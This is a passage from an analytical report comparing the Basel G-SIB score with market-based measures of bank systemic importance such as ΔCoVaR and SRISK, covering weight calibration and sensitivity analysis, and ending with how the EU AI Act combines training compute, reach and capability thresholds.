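| Average loss on the market's worst 1 percent of days | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ΔCoVaR (percentage points) | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Bank B suffers more in a crash, but bank A has the higher ΔCoVaR. Both results use the correlation between the bank and the system, which is the same in either direction, and the formulas differ only in the volatility they multiply it by. ΔCoVaR is defined in the direction the Basel Committee wants, but the data behind it therefore contain no evidence about whether the bank or the system caused the other's losses.

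### The ECB comparison

Busch and colleagues tested ΔCoVaR on the Basel Committee's sample of 85 banks, leaving out 12 that lacked usable share prices. For each of the remaining 73, they used three years of daily returns to estimate the link between the bank's returns and the MSCI World index, which tracks shares in developed countries and stood in for the global economy. They then divided each bank's ΔCoVaR by the sample total, as the Committee does with its indicators. Finally, they selected the banks with the highest ΔCoVaR scores, taking as many as were on the official list that year.

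Three of China's largest banks gave strange results. In most years, the shares of Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China moved against global shares on very bad days. Read literally, this means that their failure would benefit the world economy. The researchers thought that the choice of index was probably to blame and removed the three banks from their main results, which brought ΔCoVaR closer to the Basel score:

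| Agreement between ΔCoVaR and Basel scores | With the three banks | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the final Basel score | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with size | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with interconnectedness | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Correlation with cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Rank correlation with the Basel score, 2014–18 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Overlap between the two lists, 2014–18 | 52% | 58% |

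The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the banks, is low at 0.28. The overlap is 58 percent, but the official list covers so much of the sample that a random list of the same length would match it on roughly 40 percent of the banks.

Removing the Chinese banks is defensible in a research paper, but a regulator could not do it, because ICBC is in bucket 3 of the 2026 list. The researchers also recognised the results as implausible only because they already believed these banks matter, so they relied on the kind of judgement that a market measure might otherwise replace.

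The Basel and ΔCoVaR rankings differ most for some very prominent banks. In 2018, JP Morgan Chase had the highest Basel score but ranked about twentieth by ΔCoVaR. Deutsche Bank ranked fourth by the Basel score and below fiftieth by ΔCoVaR. Nordea, which was not on the official list, had the highest ΔCoVaR. Ten banks would have qualified as G-SIBs by ΔCoVaR in at least three of the five years without being on the official list at the time, and five of them were Canadian. Two of those five, Royal Bank of Canada and Toronto Dominion, are on the list today, but their Basel scores were already close to the cut-off.

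The measures are somewhat related, since average ΔCoVaR was higher for official G-SIBs than for other banks from 2007 to 2018. The gap has narrowed since 2011, when the G-SIB rules first appeared. This could mean that the rules are working, but it could also have other causes.

### Stability from year to year

The researchers also found that the correlation between one year's scores and the next was 0.99 for the Basel score and 0.62 for ΔCoVaR. The 0.62 overstates ΔCoVaR's stability, because consecutive three-year windows share two years of data. A capital rule based on ΔCoVaR would often move banks between buckets, and banks cannot raise or release billions in capital every year without cost.

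Using all past data instead of three years raised the year-to-year correlation to 0.96 but lowered the rank correlation with the Basel score from 0.28 to 0.20. The researchers also tried three other variants: adding controls for economic conditions, replacing the global index with an index of banks, and defining distress as a one-in-20 event. Across all the variants, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.32 and the overlap from 53 to 62 percent. The averages were similar, but many individual banks had very different scores depending on the variant.

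A bank's payments business or foreign network changes slowly, so a good measure of the harm its failure would do should change slowly too. The Basel score's stability does not by itself make it right, though, since a score can be wrong in the same way every year.

### Other comparisons

The market measures also disagree with each other. Benoit and colleagues compared them for 94 American financial firms, each worth more than $5 billion in mid-2007, on every trading day from 2000 to 2010. They listed the top ten firms by SRISK, by ΔCoVaR and by marginal expected shortfall (MES), which is a firm's average loss on days when the market falls sharply. On average, the SRISK and ΔCoVaR lists had 9.9 percent of their firms in common, about the same as two random lists of ten from the 94 would. The overlap was 18.9 percent between the MES and SRISK lists and 43 percent between the MES and ΔCoVaR lists.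 On 45.7 percent of the days, no firm was on all three lists.

On the last day of 2010, the SRISK list included Bank of America, Citigroup and JP Morgan Chase. The ΔCoVaR list included H&R Block, which prepares tax returns, and Janus Capital, a fund manager. H&R Block's failure seems unlikely to bring down the banking system.

Benoit and colleagues found simple explanations for these differences. Firms' liabilities explained 83 percent of the variation in SRISK between firms, and beta explained 95 percent of the variation in MES. No single characteristic explained more than about a third of the variation in ΔCoVaR. Over time, however, each firm's ΔCoVaR moved in exact proportion to its own value at risk, because their method estimated one fixed slope per firm. With that method, a bank's ΔCoVaR rises only when its own shares become riskier. The ECB researchers avoided this by re-estimating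 the slope over time.

SRISK is thus closer to the Basel score in one respect, since both give a lot of weight to size. Even so, sorting 26 listed G-SIBs into four buckets by SRISK for 2014 to 2016 puts more than half of them in a different bucket from the official one. The required capital ratio makes a large difference to the SRISK ranking. Mitsubishi UFJ had the highest SRISK in all three years when the ratio was 5.5 percent for European banks, but BNP Paribas was first in 2015 and 2016 when it was 8 percent for all banks.

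Huang, Zhou and Zhu's distressed insurance premium agrees only moderately with SRISK. The premium is the price of a hypothetical insurance policy against very large combined losses on the debts of a group of banks, and each bank's score is its share of the expected payout. The inputs are the banks' liabilities, the correlations between their shares and the default probabilities implied by credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. For the same 26 banks, the premium's rank correlation with SRISK was around 0.3 with the lower capital ratio for European banks and around 0.5 with the same ratio for all banks.

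This premium depends heavily on the threshold for calling a loss systemic. At end-2013, Japan's three G-SIBs owed 12.8 percent of the group's liabilities. If all three had failed together and creditors had lost 45 percent, the loss would have been 5.8 percent of the group's liabilities. The usual threshold is 15 percent, so the policy would have paid nothing, and the three banks ranked low. They moved up when the threshold was 5 percent. The premium also includes the probability of failure, which the Basel Committee deliberately leaves out of its score.

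Comparisons on smaller samples give similar results. *CoVaR with volatility clustering, heavy tails and non-linear dependence* (Bianchi, De Luca and Rivieccio, 2020) compares ΔCoVaR with a Basel-type score for ten listed euro-area banks from 2013 to 2018. With each set of scores rescaled to total 10,000, a bank's two scores differed by about 50 percent on average. The ΔCoVaR scores varied little from bank to bank, presumably because the measure leaves out size, while the Basel scores varied a lot. Changing the statistical model for share returns barely changed the ΔCoVaR scores. In Indonesia, where the supervisor uses a domestic version of the Basel score, that score's rank correlation with SRISK, CoVaR or MES was between 0 and 0.47 in most comparisons for 2015 to 2018, though these figures seem to rest on very few banks.

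### The case for share prices

Share prices are available every day, cost little to collect and are easy to compare across countries. The Basel score uses figures from the previous year-end, which are almost eleven months old when the FSB publishes its list. Prices also reflect what investors expect. Acharya and colleagues argue that before the 2008 crisis, regulatory capital ratios gave the false impression that banks had enough equity.

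ΔCoVaR also avoids the problems of weighting and adding, because it estimates the combined effect of everything that links a bank to the market, including direct loans, forced sales that push prices down, and assets that many banks hold. Busch and colleagues note that the complaints about double counting, amplification and proportional harm don't apply to it. But supervisors can't tell from a high ΔCoVaR which channel is responsible, so they would struggle to explain to a bank what it should change.

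Acharya and colleagues supply the strongest evidence that the measures are informative, though two of the three helped to create them. Their 2024 version covers 5,417 American financial firms from 1927 to 2023. They identified periods of stress from rises in the interest rates companies paid on bonds relative to those paid by safer borrowers. Firms that scored higher before these periods had more volatile shares and lower returns during them, especially if they were banks. The measures also improved predictions of which banks would fail, compared with using accounting data alone.

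In a later version that extends the data back to 1895, Acharya and colleagues report that the measures rank firms within a period of stress better than they predict how bad the period will be overall, and that they work best when the stress is severe. Measures that include leverage, as SRISK does, are especially informative for banks.

The data extend through the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other American regional banks, but the main findings cover all the periods of stress together, so they don't test 2023 separately. That year is also an awkward case for SRISK, which assumes a 40 percent fall in the stock market. Silicon Valley Bank instead lost money on bonds as interest rates rose and then suffered a depositor run.

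Success in predicting failures would not settle the comparison with the Basel score. In slides on their work, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret describe the goal as ranking banks by their vulnerability during a period of stress. Volatile shares, low returns and failure are outcomes for the bank itself, while a test of impact would have to measure the damage to others.

### Objections to market measures

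The main objection to ΔCoVaR is that it measures correlation, not causation. Suppose a small bank and most large ones hold the same mortgage bonds. When the bonds lose value, all their shares fall together and the small bank gets a high ΔCoVaR, even though its failure alone would hurt almost nobody. Adrian and Brunnermeier themselves warn that the measure also picks up common exposure to economic shocks and may not capture spillovers correctly. Government rescues and thin trading can also distort prices, often during crises, when supervisors most need reliable information.

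Market optimism can also make the whole system look safe. Acharya and colleagues found that average SRISK was negative in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because high share prices made firms look as if they had little debt. In the 2008 crisis it reached 120 percent of the financial sector's market value. A capital requirement tied to SRISK would therefore have been lowest when banks could most easily raise money and highest when they could not.

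Neither measure works for banks without listed shares. The ECB researchers had to leave out 12 banks, including Rabobank in the Netherlands, Crédit Mutuel in France and Norinchukin in Japan. They consider this a minor problem for a global list but a serious one for domestic lists, because in some countries only a minority of banks are listed. Indonesia has about 115 commercial banks, and the comparison there began with the 33 that were listed.

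Another objection is that ΔCoVaR can fall when risk rises. Busch and colleagues report that Löffler and Raupach (2018) found cases in which a bank's ΔCoVaR fell while the volatility of the whole banking system rose. This could happen when the bank's shares became more volatile or more sensitive to the market, or when the bank became a larger part of the index. If capital requirements depended on ΔCoVaR, a bank might be able to lower its requirement by taking more risk or growing.

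A bank's ΔCoVaR can fall when its own volatility rises, even though the index becomes riskier. Suppose a common factor with a daily volatility of 2 percent moves all banks equally, and one bank, which makes up 5 percent of the index, also has fluctuations of its own. If the volatility of those fluctuations rises from 1 to 3 percent, the index's volatility rises slightly, from 2.001 to 2.006 percent. But the bank's shares now follow the market less closely, so their correlation with the index drops from 0.91 to 0.62 and the bank's ΔCoVaR falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

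Busch and colleagues do not think that this rules out ΔCoVaR for G-SIBs. They point out that volatility bears on a bank's probability of failure, while the Basel score measures the impact of a failure, and they doubt that the cases apply to the largest global banks. They also argue that regulators would use ΔCoVaR alongside other indicators, so a bank that grew would still get a higher size score, and one that took more risk would face higher ordinary capital requirements. They also doubt that banks would manage the volatility of their own shares.

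The argument about other indicators is sound, but it supports using ΔCoVaR only as a supplement to the Basel score. The argument about impact is less convincing. In the example, the bank's ties to the rest of the system have not changed, so its failure would presumably do the same harm, yet its ΔCoVaR has fallen by almost a third. This makes the ranking unreliable even if no bank tries to exploit it.

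Busch and colleagues conclude that ΔCoVaR cannot replace the Basel indicators. They use it to fit new weights for those indicators, and suggest it could also prompt a closer look at banks that supervisors might otherwise miss. Using it this way would fit the Committee's rules on supervisory judgement, as long as supervisors then documented how the bank's failure would do harm.

### Measures based on networks

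Network measures are meant to show who affects whom, which ΔCoVaR leaves out. *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (Duong, Moneta and colleagues, 2026) estimates such a network from the daily share returns of 51 listed European banks between January 2016 and June 2025, and gives each bank two scores. The Systemic Impact Score adds up the estimated effects of a shock at the bank on all other banks, weighted by those banks' market values. The Systemic Vulnerability Score adds up the estimated effects of shocks at other banks on the bank, also weighted by the other banks' market values.

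Suppose a shock at bank A passes to bank B at 30 percent of its strength, and a shock at B passes to bank C at 50 percent. A shock at A therefore reaches C, through B, at 15 percent of its strength. If A, B and C are worth €60 billion, €20 billion and €40 billion, A's impact score is 0.3 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 12 and its vulnerability score is zero. C has an impact score of zero and a vulnerability score of 0.15 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 19.

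To determine the direction of the effects, the researchers had to assume that shocks pass along the banks in a single order within each day, with no feedback, and that the original shocks at different banks are independent. The full-sample model failed their test for independence. When they re-estimated the network 500 times on resampled data, the banks' roles as receivers of shocks were generally more reproducible than their roles as transmitters. Vulnerability is therefore easier to estimate from share prices than the impact that the Basel score is supposed to measure.

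## Can market data set the weights, and how far would the ranking change?

Supervisors who would not rank banks by share prices could still use them to set the weights in the Basel score. They would keep the indicators and choose the weights that make the score best predict a market measure of systemic importance, a procedure known as calibration. Passmore and von Hafften devised a method for this and applied it to SRISK, a bank's expected capital shortfall in a market crash. Busch and colleagues applied the same method to ΔCoVaR, the rise in the system's tail loss when a bank is in distress, because it comes closer to measuring the impact of failure. They argue that experts can identify the ways a failure does harm but can hardly judge how much each one matters. A market measure could help experts judge this if it follows the true harm at least roughly.

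### From share prices to weights

Passmore and von Hafften's method takes size out of the other indicators first, to limit the instability that correlated indicators cause in a regression. Busch and colleagues used data for 2014 to 2018, when the score had twelve indicators, and worked in four steps:

1. They regressed each of the other eleven indicators on total exposures and kept the residual, the part that total exposures does not predict. If banks with 200 points for total exposures typically have 190 for custody, a bank with 200 and 500 has a custody residual of 310.
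2. They ran a factor analysis on the residuals, kept the three pairs of indicators described earlier as three factors, and dropped the other five indicators.
3. They regressed the banks' ΔCoVaR scores on total exposures and the three factors.
4. They converted the coefficients into weights that add up to 100 percent.

The third step gave this equation:

**ΔCoVaR score = 142.4 + 0.0658 × total exposures + 0.107 × cross-border factor + 0.0504 × underwriting and derivatives factor + 0.0253 × payments and custody factor**

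The four coefficients after the constant sum to 0.2485. Size accounts for 0.0658 of this, or 26.5 percent, and the cross-border factor accounts for 0.107, or 43 percent. The researchers then split each factor's weight between its two indicators in proportion to their loadings, so cross-border claims and liabilities got 21.5 percent each.

### Weights that contradict each other

Bianchi and colleagues instead searched for the five category weights that would bring banks' scores closest to their ΔCoVaR scores, using ten euro-area banks from 2013 to 2018. The new weights reduced the average gap between the two scores from about 50 percent to about 30 percent. The table compares these weights with those from the ECB study, which Busch and colleagues calculated both with and without the three Chinese banks whose shares moved against the global index.

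| Weight, in percent | Basel rule, 2014–18 | ΔCoVaR, without the three Chinese banks | ΔCoVaR, with them | ΔCoVaR, ten euro-area banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 20 | 26.5 | 0 | 18–30 |
| Interconnectedness | 20 | 0 | 0 | 70–82 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 20 | 43 | 54 | 0 |
| Payments and custody | 13.3 | 10.2 | 13 | 0 |
| Underwriting | 6.7 | 10.3 | 17 | 0 |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.7 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
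| Level 3 assets and trading securities | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both studies used ΔCoVaR, but the ECB study gives the largest weight to cross-border activity and none to interconnectedness, while the other gives interconnectedness at least 70 percent and cross-border activity nothing. The ranges in the last column come from different statistical models of share returns.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that ΔCoVaR seems to be correlated only with size and interconnectedness. A weight of zero is weak evidence that a category is uncorrelated with ΔCoVaR, because a correlated category can still get no weight if another fits slightly better. Their result probably has more to do with how evenly banks share each activity. ΔCoVaR scores differ little from bank to bank, so the fit favours the categories that vary least, and size and interconnectedness had the smallest spreads of the five categories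 in the end-2014 data.

With SRISK as the target, the results differ again. According to Busch and colleagues, Passmore and von Hafften found the highest weights for total exposures and international activities, zero for market activities such as underwriting, and small negative weights for payments and custody. Passmore and von Hafften explain the negative weights by suggesting that, among banks of the same size, investors expect those with more payments and custody business to hold up better in a downturn. That may well be true, but it concerns the bank's own resilience, and a very safe bank can still be very hard to replace. With a negative weight, a bank could lower its score by taking over more of the world's payments.

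Even taken alone, the ECB study's regression is a weak basis for a capital rule. Its adjusted R-squared is 0.15, so size and the three factors explain only about 15 percent of the variation in ΔCoVaR scores. Most of a typical bank's predicted score comes from the constant of 142.4, which is the same for every bank. If two banks have the same factors, one with 400 points for total exposures has a predicted ΔCoVaR score only 20 points higher than one with 100. The fourth step discards the constant and scales up the small remaining effects to total 100 percent, which makes the final weights look much more certain than the evidence justifies.

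The size coefficient is also uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.136, which gives size a weight of zero to 43 percent if the other coefficients are held fixed. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 317 observations cover the same banks year after year.

When the researchers put the three Chinese banks back, the size coefficient became slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they set its weight to zero. This version explains 23 percent of the variation, more than their preferred version. Even if the exclusion was sensible, leaving out three of the 73 banks raised the weight on size from zero to 27 percent.

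### A test with a known answer

Busch and colleagues also ran the method with the Basel score itself in place of ΔCoVaR, to see how much of the difference between their results and Passmore and von Hafften's came from the different sample. This also tests the method, because the true weights of the Basel score are known. The regression explained 98 percent of the variation, but it gave size a weight of 67 percent, cross-border activity 14 percent and interconnectedness zero, when the true weight of each is 20 percent.

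Most of this comes from the first step, which takes size out of the other indicators, so total exposures picks up the effects of whatever usually comes with a big balance sheet. The 27 percent for size in the ΔCoVaR version includes those effects. Interconnectedness is closely tied to size, so after the method dropped it, most of its 20 percent went to total exposures.

The study's appendix gives a formula that corrects for part of this. Each factor is built from residuals, so rewriting the score in terms of the original indicators should lower the size coefficient by the amount the first step removed from them. The published weights are each coefficient's share of the total, which appears to leave this correction out. Every indicator is a share of a sample total, so one more point of size probably goes with about one more point of each other indicator. On that assumption, the corrected size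 coefficient is about −0.12, which is 0.0658 minus the sum of the three factor coefficients, 0.1827.

A negative coefficient means that if two banks have the same cross-border, derivatives, payments and other business, the one with the larger balance sheet gets the lower score. No supervisor could use such a weight, because a bank could reduce its capital requirement by growing. In the test on the Basel score, the same correction would lower the weight on size from 67 percent to about 50, still far above 20.

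### New weights, almost the same list

The ECB study's weights differ greatly from the Basel weights, but Busch and colleagues found that they produce nearly the same ranking. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.94 for 2014 to 2018, and 89 percent of the designated banks were the same. When they ranked banks by ΔCoVaR directly, 58 percent were the same. Very few banks changed bucket under the ECB study's weights. Passmore and von Hafften also found that their SRISK weights would have changed few surcharges.

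Busch and colleagues expected this because the indicators are highly correlated, so moving weight between categories mostly replaces one high number with another. The correlation also means that two very different sets of weights can predict ΔCoVaR almost equally well, and small changes in the sample can change which set fits best.

The 89 percent agreement is therefore reassuring about the list, but it is not evidence for either set of weights. On a list of about 30 banks, it also means that about three would be replaced.

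Market data would change the surcharges much more than the list. In *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, Jiron, Passmore and Werman (2021) kept the Basel weights, removed the cap on substitutability, and used ΔCoVaR to estimate how fast harm rises with the score. They converted each bank's ΔCoVaR to dollars by multiplying it by the bank's market value, and found that this dollar figure rises by about 50% for each extra 100 points. By this estimate, the failure of JP Morgan Chase, which had an uncapped score of 565 at the end of 2018, would do more than five times as much harm as the failure of a bank with 150 points, although its score is less than four times as high.

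They combined this with an estimate of how far capital reduces the chance of failure. With no surcharge, a large bank in their model has a 2.15 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a surcharge of 1 percent lowers that to 1.45 percent. They then calculated the surcharge that would make the expected harm the same for every bank:

| Bank, end-2018 | Basel surcharge | Surcharge based on ΔCoVaR |
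| --- | --- | --- |
| JP Morgan Chase | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Citigroup | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| HSBC | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Bank of America | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| ING | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| State Street | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Royal Bank of Canada | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The score and the dollar measure are related partly by construction, since a big bank usually has a high market value whatever its ΔCoVaR. A rise in the share price would also increase the estimated harm even if the bank's business stayed the same. The steepness of the new schedule is therefore open to doubt, but the schedule shows that the step from score to capital matters more than the category weights for most banks on the list.

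### Where the weights still matter

Moving 5 percentage points of weight from one category to another changes a bank's score by 5 percent of the difference between its two category scores. For a bank with 300 points in one category and 100 in the other, that is 10 points. A 10-point change makes no difference to the capital requirement of a bank in the middle of a bucket, but a much smaller change can decide whether a bank near the 130-point cut-off is on the list. Toronto Dominion scored 131 at the end of 2018, so the same shift could have taken it below 130 if its two category scores had differed by only 40 points.

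Several banks are usually this close to the cut-off. Supervisors chose the cut-off of 130 by judgement, and Jiron and colleagues replaced it with one based on gaps in the data. For each indicator, they used a clustering program to separate the main group of banks from those with unusually large shares. They then combined the largest share in each main group into a single score of 152, which they rounded to 150. The higher cut-off would have removed Toronto Dominion, Standard Chartered (140 points) and UniCredit (142) from the list. Whether a bank this close is listed depends as much on the cut-off as on the weights.

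Weights also matter for specialised banks, as four invented banks show. Each has 132 points under the Basel rule, just enough for the list, but with a different mix of business:

- The even bank has 132 points in every category.
- The domestic lender has 250 points for size, 200 for interconnectedness, 100 for complexity, 90 for substitutability and 20 for cross-jurisdictional activity.
- The international bank has 300 points for cross-jurisdictional activity, 100 each for size and interconnectedness, 90 for complexity and 70 for substitutability.
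- The custody bank has 600 points each for payments and custody and 60 for everything else.

| Score with each set of weights | Basel rule | ΔCoVaR, without the three Chinese banks | ΔCoVaR, with them | ΔCoVaR, ten euro-area banks (30% size, 70% interconnectedness) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even bank | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Domestic lender | 132 | 103 | 54 | 215 |
| International bank | 132 | 179 | 197 | 100 |
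| Custody bank | 132 | 115 | 130 | 60 |

The even bank's score is the same whatever the weights. Each of the other three banks is on the list with some sets of weights and off it with others, and the domestic lender has either the highest score of the four or the lowest. A few cases like these hardly affect a rank correlation in a sample of 75 banks, but they are the cases in which the choice of weights expresses a real judgement, such as whether a bank with little foreign business can be a global danger.

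Third, weights matter when the categories are weakly correlated. Suppose that the five categories have the same spread and that every pair has the same correlation. The next table shows how closely the equally weighted score would then agree with the score based on the ECB study's preferred weights, and with a score that uses only one category.

| Correlation between every pair of categories | Correlation of the equally weighted score with the ΔCoVaR-weighted score | Correlation of the equally weighted score with one category alone |
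| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.69 (the average for the banks) | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The five categories are correlated enough among banks that a regulator could drop four of them and still get a broadly similar ranking. If the categories were unrelated, dropping four would produce a very different ranking. The weights therefore have little effect on the ranking of banks, but they could matter more in a composite score for firms whose strengths vary more across categories.

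American data suggest that the indicators also move together over time. Campbell and Tong (2025), in *The Rising Tide of Safe Assets and Large Bank Capital Requirements*, examined the second US score, which has five parts including short-term funding, for the eight American G-SIBs from late 2016 to late 2024. They found that a single factor, most closely related to balance-sheet size, approximates the score well. Both work for the Financial Services Forum, the big banks' lobby, and use the finding to question whether the score measures systemic risk at all. Their result supports the general point about overlap but is less relevant to the ranking. The US score uses fixed coefficients, so general growth in banking can account for much of the common movement without explaining why one bank scores higher than another.

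### Testing every choice at once

Busch and colleagues changed the weights and left the rest of the formula alone. The OECD handbook recommends a broader test for any composite score. An uncertainty analysis measures how much the ranking could vary because of all the debatable choices behind it, and a sensitivity analysis then divides that variation among the choices. The handbook demonstrates the procedure on the Technology Achievement Index:

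1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, and the alternatives for each. For the index these are how to fill in missing data, how to normalise, which indicator to leave out (if any), how to set the weights and how to combine the indicators.
2. Give every alternative a probability. Three ways of combining the indicators, for instance, might each get one third.
3. Draw one alternative at random for every choice, calculate the whole index, and record each country's rank.
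4. Repeat this many times, and report the range of ranks for each country.

Some combinations have to be left out, such as standardised values with a geometric mean. The handbook also suggests a single number for the stability of the whole ranking, the average shift in rank:

**average shift = (1 ÷ M) × Σ |reference rank − new rank|**

Here M is the number of countries and the sum covers all of them. The handbook ranks 23 countries by three methods, all with equal weights. Compared with the linear ranking, the geometric mean moves a country by 3.0 places on average, and pairwise voting moves it by 1.7. The shifts vary widely between countries. The geometric mean moves Singapore down 10 places, while Japan is fourth with all three methods. A range for each country, or each bank, is therefore more useful than one figure for the whole list.

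The analyst has to vary the choices together because the effect of one can depend on another. At the end of 2018, for example, State Street had 140 points with the cap on substitutability and 157 without it. With a cut-off of 130, it would have been on the list either way, but if the cut-off had been raised to 150, it would have stayed on only without the cap. An analyst who tried each change separately would have concluded that the cap did not affect whether State Street was a G-SIB.

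A sensitivity analysis would also help regulators decide what to study next. If most of the variation in a bank's rank came from the combining rule, for instance, better estimates of the weights would do little to make that rank more certain.

For banks, an analyst could vary the category weights, the normalisation (shares or standardised scores), the cap, the combining rule and the list of indicators, then report each bank's range of scores and the proportion of runs in which it qualifies as a G-SIB. Some alternatives change the scale of the scores, so the analyst would have to reset the cut-off each time, perhaps by always designating the same number of banks.

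The ranges still depend on someone's choice of alternatives and their probabilities. For example, including the weights fitted to ten euro-area banks would greatly widen the range for a custody bank. A narrow range also doesn't prove that the score measures harm, because every variant uses the same data. If the Basel Committee has left out something important, such as short-term funding, the bank rankings could be very stable and still be wrong.

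Neither the Basel Committee nor the Federal Reserve appears to publish an analysis of this kind for its bank scores. Regulators do estimate how a planned rule change would affect banks' scores, but those estimates do not show how much the current ranking depends on choices the regulator is not reconsidering. Outsiders could run the analysis with the figures the Committee publishes.

A regulator may have reason not to publish such ranges, because a bank that qualified in only 60 percent of the runs could use that figure to contest its designation. But supervisors can already overrule the score, and the ranges would help them decide which banks to examine. Toronto Dominion, one point above the cut-off of 130 in 2018, would have been an obvious candidate, as would any bank just below the cut-off that qualifies with most other reasonable weights.

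## How do AI rules and indices now combine compute, reach and capability?

No regulator scores AI developers the way the Basel Committee scores banks, so there are no official weights to test. Existing AI laws set thresholds for single quantities and link them with "or", so that one high figure brings a model under the rules, or with "and", so that one low figure keeps a developer out. The weighted scores that exist for AI models combine only capability tests.

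Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Reach is how many people and businesses use a developer's models, directly or through other products. Capability is what a model can do, as measured by tests.

### The EU's "or" rule

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced models of the kind behind chatbots. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two ways to fall into this group, either of which is enough.

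A model can qualify by having high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, although the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also decide that a model qualifies because it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

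For these individual decisions, the Commission must take into account seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Council of the EU text from 2024 lists them as follows, with the dimension that each one mainly measures added here:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Dimension |
| --- | --- |
| Number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) | Scale of the model |
| Quality or size of the training data | Scale of the model |
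| Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy use | Compute |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Capability |
| Test results, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability |
| Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Reach |
| Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The annex has no weights and sets no minimum number of criteria for a model to meet. Its only numerical threshold is 10,000 business users, and a model that reaches it meets one criterion but is not classified on that basis alone. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Commission bases its decision on an "overall assessment" of the criteria.

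An equally weighted score built from this list would have the same grouping problem as the bank scores. Parameters, data and compute tend to grow together, and they would get three sevenths of the weight, while capability and reach would get two sevenths each. The Commission can avoid this by using its judgement, but then a provider cannot calculate how close its model is to designation. Bank supervisors also use judgement, but only to depart from a published score, and they expect to do so rarely.

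The Act is also unclear about whether reach alone can qualify a model as a systemic risk. Under Recital 111, a model can qualify through either high-impact capabilities or significant market impact due to its reach. Article 3 instead defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities and mentions reach as one way the risk affects the market. A model of ordinary ability with 100 million users would therefore qualify under the recital but perhaps not under the definition. In early 2025 the European Commission named capability tests, number of users, scalability and access to tools as possible grounds for designation, without ranking them.

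### Compute as a proxy for capability

In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published studies by outside experts on how to apply these criteria, including one each on compute, capability and reach. The compute study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), calls compute the best available sign of a model's capabilities before release. A company can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it without seeing the model. There is also good evidence linking compute to capability. Among 231 language models, those with larger training runs were better at predicting the next piece of a text, the task on which developers first train such models.

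The link between training compute and capability has weakened because developers now also improve models after pre-training, the initial training stage. Post-training can considerably improve particular skills with comparatively little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Some models also use more compute while working out an answer, which improves results without adding to the training total. Erben and colleagues report that, beyond pre-training, compute is only weakly related to average performance over many tasks and is a poor guide to performance on any one of them.

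Under Recital 111, a compute total adds together pre-training, further training on narrower data, and the generation of artificial training data. Every operation counts the same, so a developer that moves 10^24 operations from pre-training to post-training leaves the total unchanged, even if the model becomes much better at reasoning. Compensability is therefore an issue within this one indicator too.

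Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a fixed threshold soon catches models far behind the leaders. As an alternative, they discuss a threshold that moves with the frontier, set for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. A model's status would then depend on what other developers do, as a bank's Basel score depends on other banks. They think the most serious drawback of a moving threshold is that it may not properly account for better algorithms, which achieve similar capabilities with less compute. They add that developers would find it harder to plan and that leading laboratories could influence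 the threshold through what they disclose.

They would also use capability to check reported compute. If a model performed unusually well for the compute its developer declared, the regulator would investigate. This check becomes less reliable as the link between compute and capability weakens, because a very efficient developer looks the same as one that under-reports.

### A weighted average of capability tests

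Of the three studies, the one on capability comes closest to the Basel method. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine a model's test results in a weighted average and compare it with the score of a reference model. They take the weights from principal components analysis, one of the methods in the OECD handbook. Their worked example covers 33 models and four tests:

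**score = 3.27 G + 2.60 P + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25**

G is the result on GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than 30 minutes, and P is the result on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with ten options. M is the result on MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test, and H is the result on HumanEval, which consists of programming tasks. Each result enters the formula as a fraction, so 73.5 percent becomes 0.735. For illustration, the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which sets the threshold at 0.99.

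After standardisation, each of the four tests has a weight between 23 and 26 percent. The coefficients in the formula differ more because the method divides each weight by the spread of results on that test. An extra percentage point on GPQA-diamond therefore adds about 1.65 times as much to the score as one on HumanEval, where the models' results vary more.

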